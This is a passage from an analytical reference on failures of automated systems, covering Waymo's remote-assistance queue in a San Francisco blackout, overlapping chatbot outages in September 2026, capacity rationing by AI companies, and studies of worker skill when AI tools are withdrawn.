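| Driving time between requests | Agent's time per request | Cars waiting | Wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 minute | Hardly any | Seconds |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 230 | 3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 580 | 8 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 580 | 17 minutes |

If each car requests help every 15 minutes, there is practically no queue, but at one request every ten minutes, nearly a quarter of the fleet is waiting for an agent. That may be why the cars seemed to manage all afternoon and then got into trouble within an hour. At 5 pm, the signal outages only had to raise the request rate slightly above what the agents could answer.

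The real queue was probably more complicated than this. Waymo certifies each agent for particular kinds of request, so some may have been unable to help, and the agents also had to serve other cities. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that night. Agents may then have to free the cars in the right order, which takes longer, and the table shows the effect of longer handling times. Smith also warns that a badly run queue can cause delays that spiral well beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause, much as Amazon's lease software got stuck on expired attempts in October 2025.

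The surge in requests also overloaded the hotline that emergency crews use to get a car moved when it blocks an ambulance. Waymo told the city's supervisors that the surge had delayed its answers to emergency services. Dispatchers had trouble with the hotline before the blackout too. On 8 June 2025 they made five calls, totalling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

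Waymo could have met the demand in the example with 100 agents, but the extra 30 would have little to do on a normal day. It could also have taken cars off the road sooner. In the example, withdrawing about 230 of the 1,000 cars would end the queue. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and cuts the number of available cars if necessary. Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after the surge began, and by then it had to withdraw the whole fleet.

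### Drivers who decide for themselves

A human driver at a dark traffic signal stops, looks around and goes, without asking anyone. Each car has its own driver to make decisions, so the capacity to make them grows with the number of cars. No driver has to wait for an answer because another made a mistake. Cars with human drivers are also easier to move. A driver in the way of an ambulance will normally pull over at once. With a robotaxi, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside microphone, and if the company cannot move the car remotely, they take control of it themselves. Joseph Augusto, a ride-hailing driver, told the CPUC conference that he had been stuck in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo with no driver to talk to.

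But human drivers did not keep traffic moving that evening either. Waymo blames the citywide gridlock mainly on the number of traffic lights that were out. Fewer cars can get through a junction without working lights, whether people or software are driving. Police had to direct traffic by hand, and the city advised people to stay at home. The BART regional railway and the city's light rail also cut back service. Nobody has estimated how traffic would have flowed without the robotaxis.

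On ordinary days, Waymo's cars seem to be much safer than human drivers. Waymo reports that over their first 127 million driverless miles, they had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. If that is right, the disruption they caused in one blackout hardly outweighs the benefit. But Koopman called the blackout "just a shot across the bow", and the disruption in an earthquake might outweigh it, since an earthquake could block roads, start fires and cut mobile networks all at once.

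### Evacuation

Private cars are a distributed reserve for evacuation, as the boats were in 2001. Households buy them for work and shopping, and can use them to leave in an emergency without asking anyone. In late 2024 an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended analysis of "potential skill or labor loss for evacuations and other emergency situations", as quoted by Smith. The government has since disbanded the committee. The labour presumably includes bus and taxi drivers, whom a city might ask to drive people out. People who stop driving because a robotaxi is cheaper could also lose skill, as people can when they hand other work over to machines.

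A shared fleet can be small because private cars stand idle most of the day, but in an evacuation everyone needs a car at about the same time. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, 40,000 households have one car each and the roads out can carry 4,000 cars an hour. If each household leaves in its own car, the evacuation takes ten hours.

Now suppose that 4,000 shared cars have replaced the 40,000 private ones. Each carries four people and needs three hours to drive out, return and load again. The cars have to make 25,000 trips, and the last leaves after about 18 hours. With 7,000 shared cars, the town would empty in the same ten hours as before. With 12,000, still less than a third of the number of private cars, it would empty in just over six, because cars carrying four people use less road per person than private cars carrying two or three. But if 4,000 cars meet the town's daily needs,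 an operator has no commercial reason to keep another 8,000.

In an evacuation, robotaxis could most help people who own no car or cannot drive, who otherwise depend on a neighbour's spare seat or public transport. SFMTA's emergency duties include helping people who cannot evacuate themselves, and organisations for blind people supported Waymo's expansion in California. Unlike a volunteer, a robotaxi could collect someone without a driver having to enter a danger zone, but only if the service is running. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley have called for emergency plans that allow for mass dependence on self-driving cars, overwhelmed remote staff and lost communications.

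Waymo's present fleet is too small to add much to San Francisco's surge capacity or take much away. A thousand cars with four passengers each could move 4,000 people at a time, and the city still has its private cars. But the blackout revealed a problem that a larger fleet would share. The cars are electric and charge at depots, and the power cut had reached those depots by mid-afternoon.

### Waymo's fixes

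By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It could also mark an area as blacked out, which tells cars there why the signals are dark, so they send fewer requests. This should work well in another power cut because it reduces the requests instead of adding staff to answer them. A different emergency could make every car request help with some other problem, which Waymo would also need to have foreseen.

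At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and said it had given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company might also pay workers from firms such as the delivery service DoorDash to help stalled cars. These workers would be the older kind of distributed reserve, people already on the streets. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood wanted Waymo to be able to call on a much larger workforce in emergencies. The company declined to say how many cars it has per remote agent or when it would add capacity.

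### California's rules

San Francisco cannot regulate robotaxis. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where they may drive, and the CPUC oversees passenger service. A state law, AB 1777, lets emergency crews tell robotaxis to stay out of an area. Mahmood said the law also requires an answer within 30 seconds, but one dispatcher had waited about 50 minutes.

The city wants the state to go further and has asked the CPUC to work with the DMV to make each company write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, test it in exercises with local agencies, and share data on where and for how long its cars stop. Two weeks earlier, Waymo had told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the current rule-making to address. The city's request seems reasonable because its dispatchers could not get through to the company for much of the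 evening.

The CPUC has dealt with the matter mostly through permits. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion plans, citing the blackout and the risk of cars blocking buses and trolleys. CPUC staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of the application, but in May they asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) approved the expansion on 14 August, after Waymo described its response teams and its messages to riders. The approval did not require Waymo to show that its written plan works.

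The DMV has been stricter, for other reasons. From 11 November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also limited freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. While such a ban lasts, the cars cannot use the roads most people would take to evacuate a city.

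### Later tests in 2026

Waymo's fleet had trouble in San Francisco at least twice more in 2026. On 4 July, dozens of cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of battery and needed towing. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they blocked traffic for hours. Human drivers were stuck in the same jam, and any electric car can run out of battery, but a driver who sees the charge falling can decide to leave the road and park.

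On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets across the Bay Area. Waymo had reduced its fleet in response to the forecast, and it paused service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down elsewhere in the city. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) attributes several traffic jams to cars that could not get through the water. Neither event involved a mass failure of traffic signals, so neither tested Waymo's fix for blackouts.

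Five days later, with more storms on the way, Waymo stopped all service in San Francisco from 4 am, with no date for its return. Lurie said the city appreciated the decision, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). Withdrawing early keeps the cars out of the way of ambulances and spares the remote staff a surge of requests, but people who rely on robotaxis have to find another way to travel during the storm.

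## The overlapping chatbot outages of 3 September 2026

A company that relies on one AI model can keep an account with a rival as a backup, which costs far less than a second data centre. On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, this precaution failed many businesses because Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, chatbots from three competing companies, all broke down during the same few hours.

### The morning in Pacific time

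According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Anthropic's Claude had problems first, with errors on several versions of the model from about 6:23 am. Seven minutes later Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI (still called xAI in many reports), went down on its website, in its phone apps and on the social network X. Grok's API, through which other companies' programs use the model, also failed. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, followed at 7:43.

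| Service | Start | End | Length | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | 2 h 53 min | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 am | 10:07 am | 3 h 37 min | Outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 am | 8:17 or 9:55 am | 34 min or 2 h 12 min | Routing error |

ChatGPT's outage has two end times because OpenAI gave two accounts. A spokesperson told WIRED that a routing error began at 7:43 and that OpenAI had a fix in place by 8:17. OpenAI also opened an incident on its status page at 7:58 and closed it at 9:55, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) treats this as another period of errors, and OpenAI's statement about routing may not cover all of it.

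The length of the overlap depends on when ChatGPT recovered. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' records and found that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. If ChatGPT was back at 8:17, the overlap was 34 minutes.

Some customers could still use Claude during the 93 minutes. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists seven affected Claude models, and by 8:25 only two, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, were still failing. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, was not on the list, though WIRED noticed that it seemed to have brief trouble shortly after 9 am. Customers who could manage with another Claude model therefore had a fallback from the same company for most of the morning.

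Many users could not switch models themselves. In a small cascade, Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models, reported its own outage because Claude and Grok were down, according to 9to5Google. Ticong points out that a program written for one company's API does not switch to another unless engineers have built the switch in advance. The article suggests taking the main model out of a workflow on an ordinary day to see whether staff can finish the same task without asking for new accounts or rewriting their prompts.

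### Microsoft's cloud

While the services were still down, 9to5Google suggested that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, might be the cause, because all three companies rent from it and complaints about it were rising. The theory was reasonable at the time. The Express Tribune's *Major AI platforms suffer outages* (2026) reports that Microsoft's business email service, Exchange Online, was also failing worldwide.

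Within hours, the evidence pointed away from a failure at a shared supplier. Microsoft reported no Azure outage that day, and WIRED found none at AWS or at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds up their traffic. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attributed its outage to an outside supplier. A rise in user complaints is weak evidence of a supplier's failure, since people who cannot reach a chatbot can only guess which company is at fault.

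### The Memphis lease

SpaceXAI has confirmed that an outage at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, took Grok down. It has not said what caused the outage, though Musk promised corrective action, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The company also apologised to "our impacted compute partners" without naming them.

The Memphis outage may also have caused Claude's errors. ITPro reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had signed a multi-billion-dollar deal to rent "all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by SpaceX, whose subsidiary SpaceXAI makes Grok. Claude therefore runs partly on SpaceX's machines. Anthropic has not said whether the outage caused the errors, and it declined to comment to WIRED.

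The circumstantial evidence that the outages were connected is fairly strong. The two services failed within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI said that tenants had been affected. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that some users also received an "Overloaded" message, which a service sends when it has more requests than it can handle, as it might after losing a large site. That detail comes from an AI-written summary, so it deserves little weight.

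Other facts fit a single shared fault less well. Claude's errors began slightly before Grok's, although company logs can be a few minutes out. Most Claude models were working again by 8:25, more than an hour and a half before Grok returned. Anthropic may have recovered sooner by moving work to Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, which it also relies on for computing, but the two outages could have had unrelated causes. If Anthropic rents the whole of Colossus 1, Grok must run on different machines, and a single fault would have had to hit something both sets of machines depend on, such as power or the network.

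Anthropic's other suppliers could have taken over all the Memphis work only if they had enough spare capacity. They probably had little, because early on a weekday in California it is mid-morning in New York and afternoon in Europe.

A business that paid for both Claude and Grok had separate contracts and status pages, and little reason to suspect that one supplier leased data centre capacity from the other. Anthropic had announced the lease, but customers could not tell from the announcement which of their requests went to Memphis. Status pages list the models that are failing and usually omit the data centres. The arrangements also change quickly, so even a careful map of suppliers' data centres made in April 2026 would have been out of date by the end of May.

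Some OpenAI customers had a similar problem six weeks earlier, on 23 July, when failed network maintenance at an outside supplier caused errors for nearly seven hours, according to OpenAI (2026). Service first recovered after three and a half hours, but the supplier's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, which are floods of traffic meant to knock a service out, then disrupted the network again. In its summary, OpenAI calls the supplier only "an infrastructure provider".

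Sometimes the shared supplier is easy to identify. On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all failed because of Cloudflare, which handled their web traffic. The Day After AI's *Cloudflare Outage* explains that Cloudflare's software uses a regularly updated file to judge whether a request comes from a person or a bot. A faulty version of the file exceeded a limit in the newer software, which returned errors. The older software kept running but misjudged much of the traffic because it gave every request a bot score of zero. Cloudflare refreshes the file often, so the fault reached most of its regions before engineers stopped it. The company told Axios (2025) that it had no evidence of an attack.

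In that failure, a customer with accounts at OpenAI and Anthropic could have lost access to both companies' websites, even though their data centres were working. In Memphis, the fault was in a data centre. A list of suppliers would need to include those behind both kinds of failure to be of much use, and most customers could compile only part of it.

### Users who switch to a rival

Rival services can also fail together without sharing infrastructure. When one stops, some of its users try another, which may fail too if enough of them arrive at once. During one ChatGPT outage, Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot gained activity, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?*.

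A service's size mainly determines whether the newcomers overload it. Suppose one service has ten times the traffic of another, and each has spare capacity equal to 20% of its own traffic. If the small service fails and all its users switch, the large one's traffic rises by 10%, which it can absorb. If the large service fails, the small one runs out of capacity once 2% of the large one's users arrive. A failure is therefore much more likely to spread from a large service to a small one than the reverse.

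On 4 June 2024 the large service, ChatGPT, failed first. OpenAI (2024) records two outages, from 11:49 pm Pacific time on 3 June to 4:10 am and from 7:14 to 10:07 am. Claude and Perplexity also had problems that morning but recovered sooner. Some people suspected a fault in the internet's shared infrastructure.

OpenAI later reported that its outage began inside its own systems. A connection-pooling service, which lets many requests share a limited number of database connections, sent surges of traffic to a database that ChatGPT depended on until the database became unavailable. Restarting the main database did not help. Engineers eventually blocked all traffic to ChatGPT, promoted a standby database and let users back in gradually. OpenAI also changed its software to wait longer after each failed attempt to connect. Repeated attempts can keep an overloaded system down, as they did with Amazon's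 lease software in October 2025.

That account rules out a shared supplier as the cause of ChatGPT's failure but does not explain the trouble at Claude and Perplexity. Users displaced from ChatGPT are a good explanation, because it was by far the most popular chatbot and its rivals had trouble during the American working morning. The earlier outage lasted longer, but it happened while most Americans were asleep, and reports of trouble at the rivals date from the second outage. Perplexity also used other companies' models, so it may have failed for the same reason as Cursor in 2026. The timing is also consistent with coincidence.

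In September 2026 the order was reversed. Some users on X suggested that people fleeing Claude and Grok had overwhelmed ChatGPT, ITPro reports. ChatGPT served 900 million people a week by July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026), and probably had more users than Claude and Grok combined. User counts may understate the load, though, because a programmer running several AI agents at once needs far more computing than someone asking for a recipe, and Claude and Codex compete for those programmers.

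The timing and type of the errors also count against an overload. ChatGPT's errors began 73 minutes after Grok's, but people who need a chatbot for work presumably try another within minutes. OpenAI fixed the routing error at 8:17, while Grok and some Claude models were still down, so their users still had reason to use ChatGPT. Users reported "404" errors, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a summary that is also AI-written. A server sends a 404 when it finds nothing at the requested address, which fits a routing error better than a shortage of capacity. A surge of new users could have exposed a weakness in the routing, and load might have contributed to the errors that lasted until 9:55, but OpenAI mentioned neither.

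Users switching services may have affected Gemini more. Its users reported failed and slow responses that morning, although Google never confirmed an outage and its public log for cloud customers lists none. If Gemini was only slow, it was still serving users, as a working rival should in an emergency.

### How often AI services fail

The remaining explanation is coincidence, and its likelihood depends on how often each service fails. The available failure counts come mostly from companies that collect status-page notices and sell outage alerts.

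Tomas (2026), the founder of one such company, IsDown, counted 55 incidents at Anthropic in February 2026, with an average length of 307 minutes, or about 281 hours in total. If none overlapped, Anthropic had an ongoing incident for 42% of the month. xAI reported no incidents, and Perplexity's took 35 minutes on average to resolve.

These figures reflect reporting habits more than reliability. Most of the incidents involved a higher error rate, a problem with a single model or a faulty feature, and many users would not have noticed them. International Business Times' *Grok Service Outages Spark Frustration in 2026* (2026) describes complaints about Grok's "high demand" errors throughout the year, so xAI's clean record probably means that it posted fewer notices.

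The listed durations are also approximate. Pulsetic lists a Claude incident on 24 August 2026 at 3 hours 24 minutes, but according to Anthropic's notice there, users saw errors for 2 hours 46 minutes. For an incident on 8 July, the listing gives 3 hours 4 minutes and the notice gives just under two hours.

Larger failures are a better guide. Claude had at least four incidents that affected several models in the eight weeks up to 3 September, including one on 29 July, and Pulsetic lists each at about three hours. At that rate, these incidents would total about 78 hours a year, roughly five times the length of Amazon's October 2025 failure. The comparison overstates the disruption to Claude because many requests succeed during such incidents. OpenAI also had four incidents in four days in July.

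Suppose each of the three services has one three-hour failure a fortnight, at random and for unrelated reasons. If each service fails *f* times an hour and every failure lasts *d* hours, any two services will overlap about 2*f*²*d* times an hour, because either one can fail while the other is down. All three will overlap about 3*f*³*d*² times an hour, because any one of them can fail while the other two are down.

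Failures do not come at random hours, however. Traffic peaks during the working day, and engineers make most of their changes then. The table therefore also shows what happens if all the failures fall within the busiest 50 hours of each week.

| Timing of failures | A given pair overlaps by chance | All three overlap by chance | ChatGPT happens to overlap with a joint failure of Claude and Grok |
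|---|---|---|---|
| Any hour of the week | Once in 2 years | Once in 160 years | 2% of joint failures |
| Busiest 50 hours only | 3 times in 2 years | Once in 14 years | 6% of joint failures |

By this estimate, two rival services should quite often be down at the same time by chance. LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026) describes one such case, on 20 April 2026. Chance alone may explain both that outage and the trouble at Claude and Perplexity in June 2024.

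Most likely, a failure in Memphis took down Grok and probably Claude on 3 September, and OpenAI made a mistake of its own while they were down. This explanation requires a coincidence with odds of perhaps one in 17 to one in 50, or better if OpenAI was having another bad spell. Three unrelated failures would have been a much bigger coincidence. This account is still a guess, because Anthropic could settle the matter but has not done so.

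The shared cause matters more to a customer choosing a failover. Unrelated failures overlap less often as each service becomes more reliable, but two services in the same building will keep failing together. So the value of a second provider (calculated later in this reference) depends on what the two providers share as well as how often each fails.

### Rationing on ordinary days

AI services also turn users away when nothing has broken. On 11 July 2025, two days after releasing Grok 4, xAI reported errors "due to capacity limitations", according to the log in DrDroid's *Status Checker*. It added machines, declared the problem over in 78 minutes, and promised more graphics chips that day to provide spare capacity. xAI evidently had chips it could deploy at short notice, as Google did when use of its video service began to climb in 2020. The complaints about "high demand" errors in 2026 suggest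 that Grok's users later used up whatever capacity xAI had added.

Its competitors have rationed openly. In March 2025 OpenAI temporarily limited how many images people could make with ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the demand was melting the company's graphics chips. Anthropic set weekly limits for subscribers to Claude Code, its coding tool, from August 2025, saying they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. In March 2026 it made subscribers' allowances run out faster during weekday peak hours. Limits like these move some work to quieter times, much as Microsoft moved background tasks to regions where it was night.

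The limits also mean that the shared pool has little slack at its busiest times. An AI company that already rations its paying customers at 9 am on a Tuesday would have little room for extra demand in a crisis, unless it paused research or training to free more machines. Renting Colossus 1 gave Anthropic more capacity for ordinary days, but that capacity may have been what failed on 3 September.

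When capacity is short, access depends mostly on price. Subscribers to more expensive plans get larger allowances than people on free accounts. Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API can pay as they go, pay extra for Priority Processing for faster and steadier responses, or accept slower responses at a discount. Cloud companies also sell reserved capacity, which customers pay for whether or not they use it. This capacity is set aside within the shared pool and protects those customers from other customers' surges.

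Paying for priority does not protect customers from a failure in the shared systems that process their requests. In another incident, according to OpenAI, a settings change made an internal service repeatedly open connections to a shared system, which used up that system's capacity. Responses slowed for both Priority Processing and pay-as-you-go customers, ChatGPT users had trouble logging in, and Codex wrongly rejected requests.

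Microsoft's priority list of March 2020 put emergency and health services first, but none of these tiers depends on what a request is for. An ambulance service on an ordinary API account waits behind a marketing agency that has paid for priority. AI companies could copy Microsoft's list, but they would first have to know which of their customers are ambulance services. That is hard when a dispatcher's software reaches the model through another company's product, as Cursor's users reach Claude. The software company would have to pass the priority on, and until it does, the emergency service's place in the queue depends on which tier that company bought.

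## How people work when their AI tool is taken away

When an AI service fails, or a customer reaches its usage limit, the obvious fallback is the staff who did the work before. They can fill in only if enough of them still work there and can still do the job. Most of the research is about whether they still can, and its results are mixed.

*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) analyses Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024. It describes frustration, anxiety and jokes, but Reddit posts don't show how much work people got done. Better evidence comes from records of work during outages and from experiments in which researchers removed the AI.

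### Customer-support agents during outages

The most encouraging results come from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,179 agents who answered customers' written questions for a large software company. The company gave agents an AI tool at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who did not yet. The tool read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. Agents with the tool resolved 14% more problems an hour. New and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more, while the most skilled resolved hardly any more. The journal version, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), reports an average gain of 15% among 5,172 agents.

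The tool occasionally failed for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it with a load test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the AI supplier's records of these failures to study how agents worked without it. Agents who had used the tool for only a month were not much faster during an outage than before they had it, but after three months they were. The gain was concentrated among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Those who mostly ignored them were no faster during outages even after many months.

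It is uncertain how much of the gain agents kept during outages. Chats were 10–15% shorter than before agents had the tool when it was working, and 15–25% shorter when it was down. Agents are unlikely to have worked better without the tool, so the outages, which were few, may have coincided with easier chats. Shorter chats also do not necessarily mean that problems were solved. But easier chats alone would not explain why the benefit grew with each month of use, or why it went to the agents who had followed the tool's advice.

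These agents also kept doing the job themselves while they had the tool. It made no suggestion in 30–40% of chats, and agents followed only 38% of the suggestions they received.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study software developers. They took public records for more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it began, and treated any change that occurred only in Italy as the ban's effect.

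Total output did not change measurably. Less experienced developers (those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later) did more. The ban raised the share of them who produced something on a given day by about two percentage points, from an average of 23%. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect peaked two days after the ban and then shrank. Experienced developers produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (the bug reports and requests on a project's to-do list), though the evidence for that drop is statistically weak.

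Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. If they are right, the ban removed a tool that was hindering some of its users, so it is a poor test of whether people can manage without a useful one.

ChatGPT had also been public for only four months, so developers had had little time to lose their skills. They could still use GitHub Copilot, a rival coding tool, and Italians searched much more for VPNs, which disguise a user's location, after the ban. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, and developers now give them much larger tasks, so I would not use this result to predict the effect of an outage in 2026.

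### Endoscopists in Poland and Japan

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). AI systems can help by marking suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics used the AI on some days but not others. In about the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. In the three months after, on days without the AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly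 changed the estimated difference.

The fall in detection is worrying, but AI may not have caused all of it. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection was also lower than in the autumn on days with the AI on, at 25.3%. A review of 20 trials had found that AI raises the rate by about eight points, so doctors working as well as they had in the autumn should have exceeded 30% with it. Something seems to have lowered detection both with and without the AI, and it could have been the change in patients.

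Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Attention might recover within the first few days of a long outage, while a lost skill would take much longer to rebuild.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a Japanese study with a different result. It covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. Doctors who already found adenomas in at least 25% of patients kept improving in examinations without AI, while those below 25% showed no significant change. This study was not randomised either, but if routine use of AI erodes skill, the loss should be easier to see after three years than after three months.

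### Experiments that remove the AI

In an experiment, researchers decide at random who gets the AI, so they can be more confident about cause and effect. But most experiments last less than a morning.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and the control group solved 74%. But the exclusion rules removed more weak participants from the control group, which probably exaggerated the gap.

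The second experiment corrected this. The researchers analysed 585 people who solved fraction problems online, about half of them with access to a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. After 11 problems the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more to solve. People who had started with the AI solved 71% of those, compared with 77% in the control group.

The loss was mainly among the 61% of AI users who said they had mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so differences between the people in each group may explain part of the gap. Those who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89%. Participants also received the same pay whether their answers were right or wrong, and an employee with a customer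 waiting has more reason to persist.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested whether the price of AI help affects how much people learn. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with or without the option of AI, then alone again. Their average rate of earning points rose by 1.95 among those who never had AI, by 1.66 when asking for it was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. The evidence for the difference between no AI and cheap AI is weak (*p* < 0.10 on a one-sided test). All three groups improved on average, so cheap help seems to have slowed learning without reducing the skill people already had.

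Two experiments with programmers are closer to ordinary work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All the developers then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

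Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. In three patterns, people asked about concepts, asked for explanations along with the code, or had the AI write code and then questioned it until they understood. Average scores for these patterns were 65–86%. In the other three, people left the coding or the debugging to the AI, and average scores were 24–39%. These figures are rough because about 26 people were spread over the six patterns.

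Coding agents go further than assistants by editing the user's files directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent. The others had to write the program themselves, with a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples. Afterwards all the students answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only a few snippets of it. They then had 20 minutes to add features using only the chatbot.

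The agent's users finished the first task faster and more accurately than the chatbot group, but understood their code much less well. They did slightly better at adding features because they started with a better program, and this advantage reversed once the researchers controlled for each student's performance on the first task. Nearly all the agent's users had at some point pasted the task's requirements into a prompt. Those who checked the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who accepted everything, but still less than the average chatbot user.

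If an outage begins halfway through a project, then, the programmer is left with good code that they understand poorly. They may still be able to make a small addition, but they are less likely to be able to find an unfamiliar fault, a task the experiment did not test.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. The table leaves out the Japanese doctors and the logic puzzles.

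| People | Time with AI | Compared with | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agents | Months | Their own work before AI | Faster |
| Italian developers | Up to four months | Other countries' developers | Mostly unchanged, newer ones slightly better |
| Polish doctors | About three months | Their own work before AI | Worse |
| People solving fractions | Minutes | People who practised alone | Worse |
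| Developers learning Trio | Up to 35 minutes | People who practised alone | Worse |
| Students with a coding agent | Up to 50 minutes | Students who wrote their own code | Understood less, extended it about as well |

When the AI is taken away, a support agent can be faster than she was before it arrived and still slower than she would be after the same months of practice alone. In an emergency, she has to be able to do the work that is waiting, and none of these studies directly measured whether she could.

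The kind of help also matters. The support tool suggested good replies, and support agents could tell from customers' answers whether a reply had worked. They could then repeat it from memory when the tool was down. A coding agent delivers a finished file, and its user can move on without learning how it works. The same tool can have either effect, as Liu and colleagues found when some people asked their assistant for hints and others asked it for answers.

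New staff have little skill to lose and may learn from AI, as the new support agents did. But if they hand over to AI the tasks people usually learn from, they may never acquire the skill, which would leave the employer with no experienced staff in ten years. Experienced staff can forget or grow careless, but they start from a much higher level. A company's senior staff could therefore pass a test without AI today even as its reserve of skilled people shrinks.

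Finally, the short experiments measure missed practice and reduced effort, not the loss of established skills, which takes longer than half an hour. The evidence on long use comes from the support agents, who improved, and from doctors, whose results conflict. The programming experiments cover only the first day with a tool, so they cannot show how two years of handing most of the work to a coding agent affects a professional.

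### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. Operators therefore get the hardest cases, which are rare and often come up when something has already gone wrong. But once the easy cases are automated, operators lose the daily practice that made them good at the hard ones.

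Bainbridge also noted that people learn little about running a machine by monitoring it. The first operators of an automated plant usually cope well because they learned the job by hand, but later operators lack that experience. The better the automation, the less practice operators get and the more their employer may need to spend on training them. She suggested having operators take over by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them in simulators.

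This applies most directly to jobs in which people seldom act. Waymo's remote staff also get only the cases that the cars cannot settle, but they handle them all day. Call centre staff likewise keep practising on difficult questions when a chatbot takes the routine ones. When the chatbot fails, experienced staff can presumably still answer the routine questions, and their problem is more likely to be the number of them. New recruits are worse off, since they no longer have easy questions to learn from.

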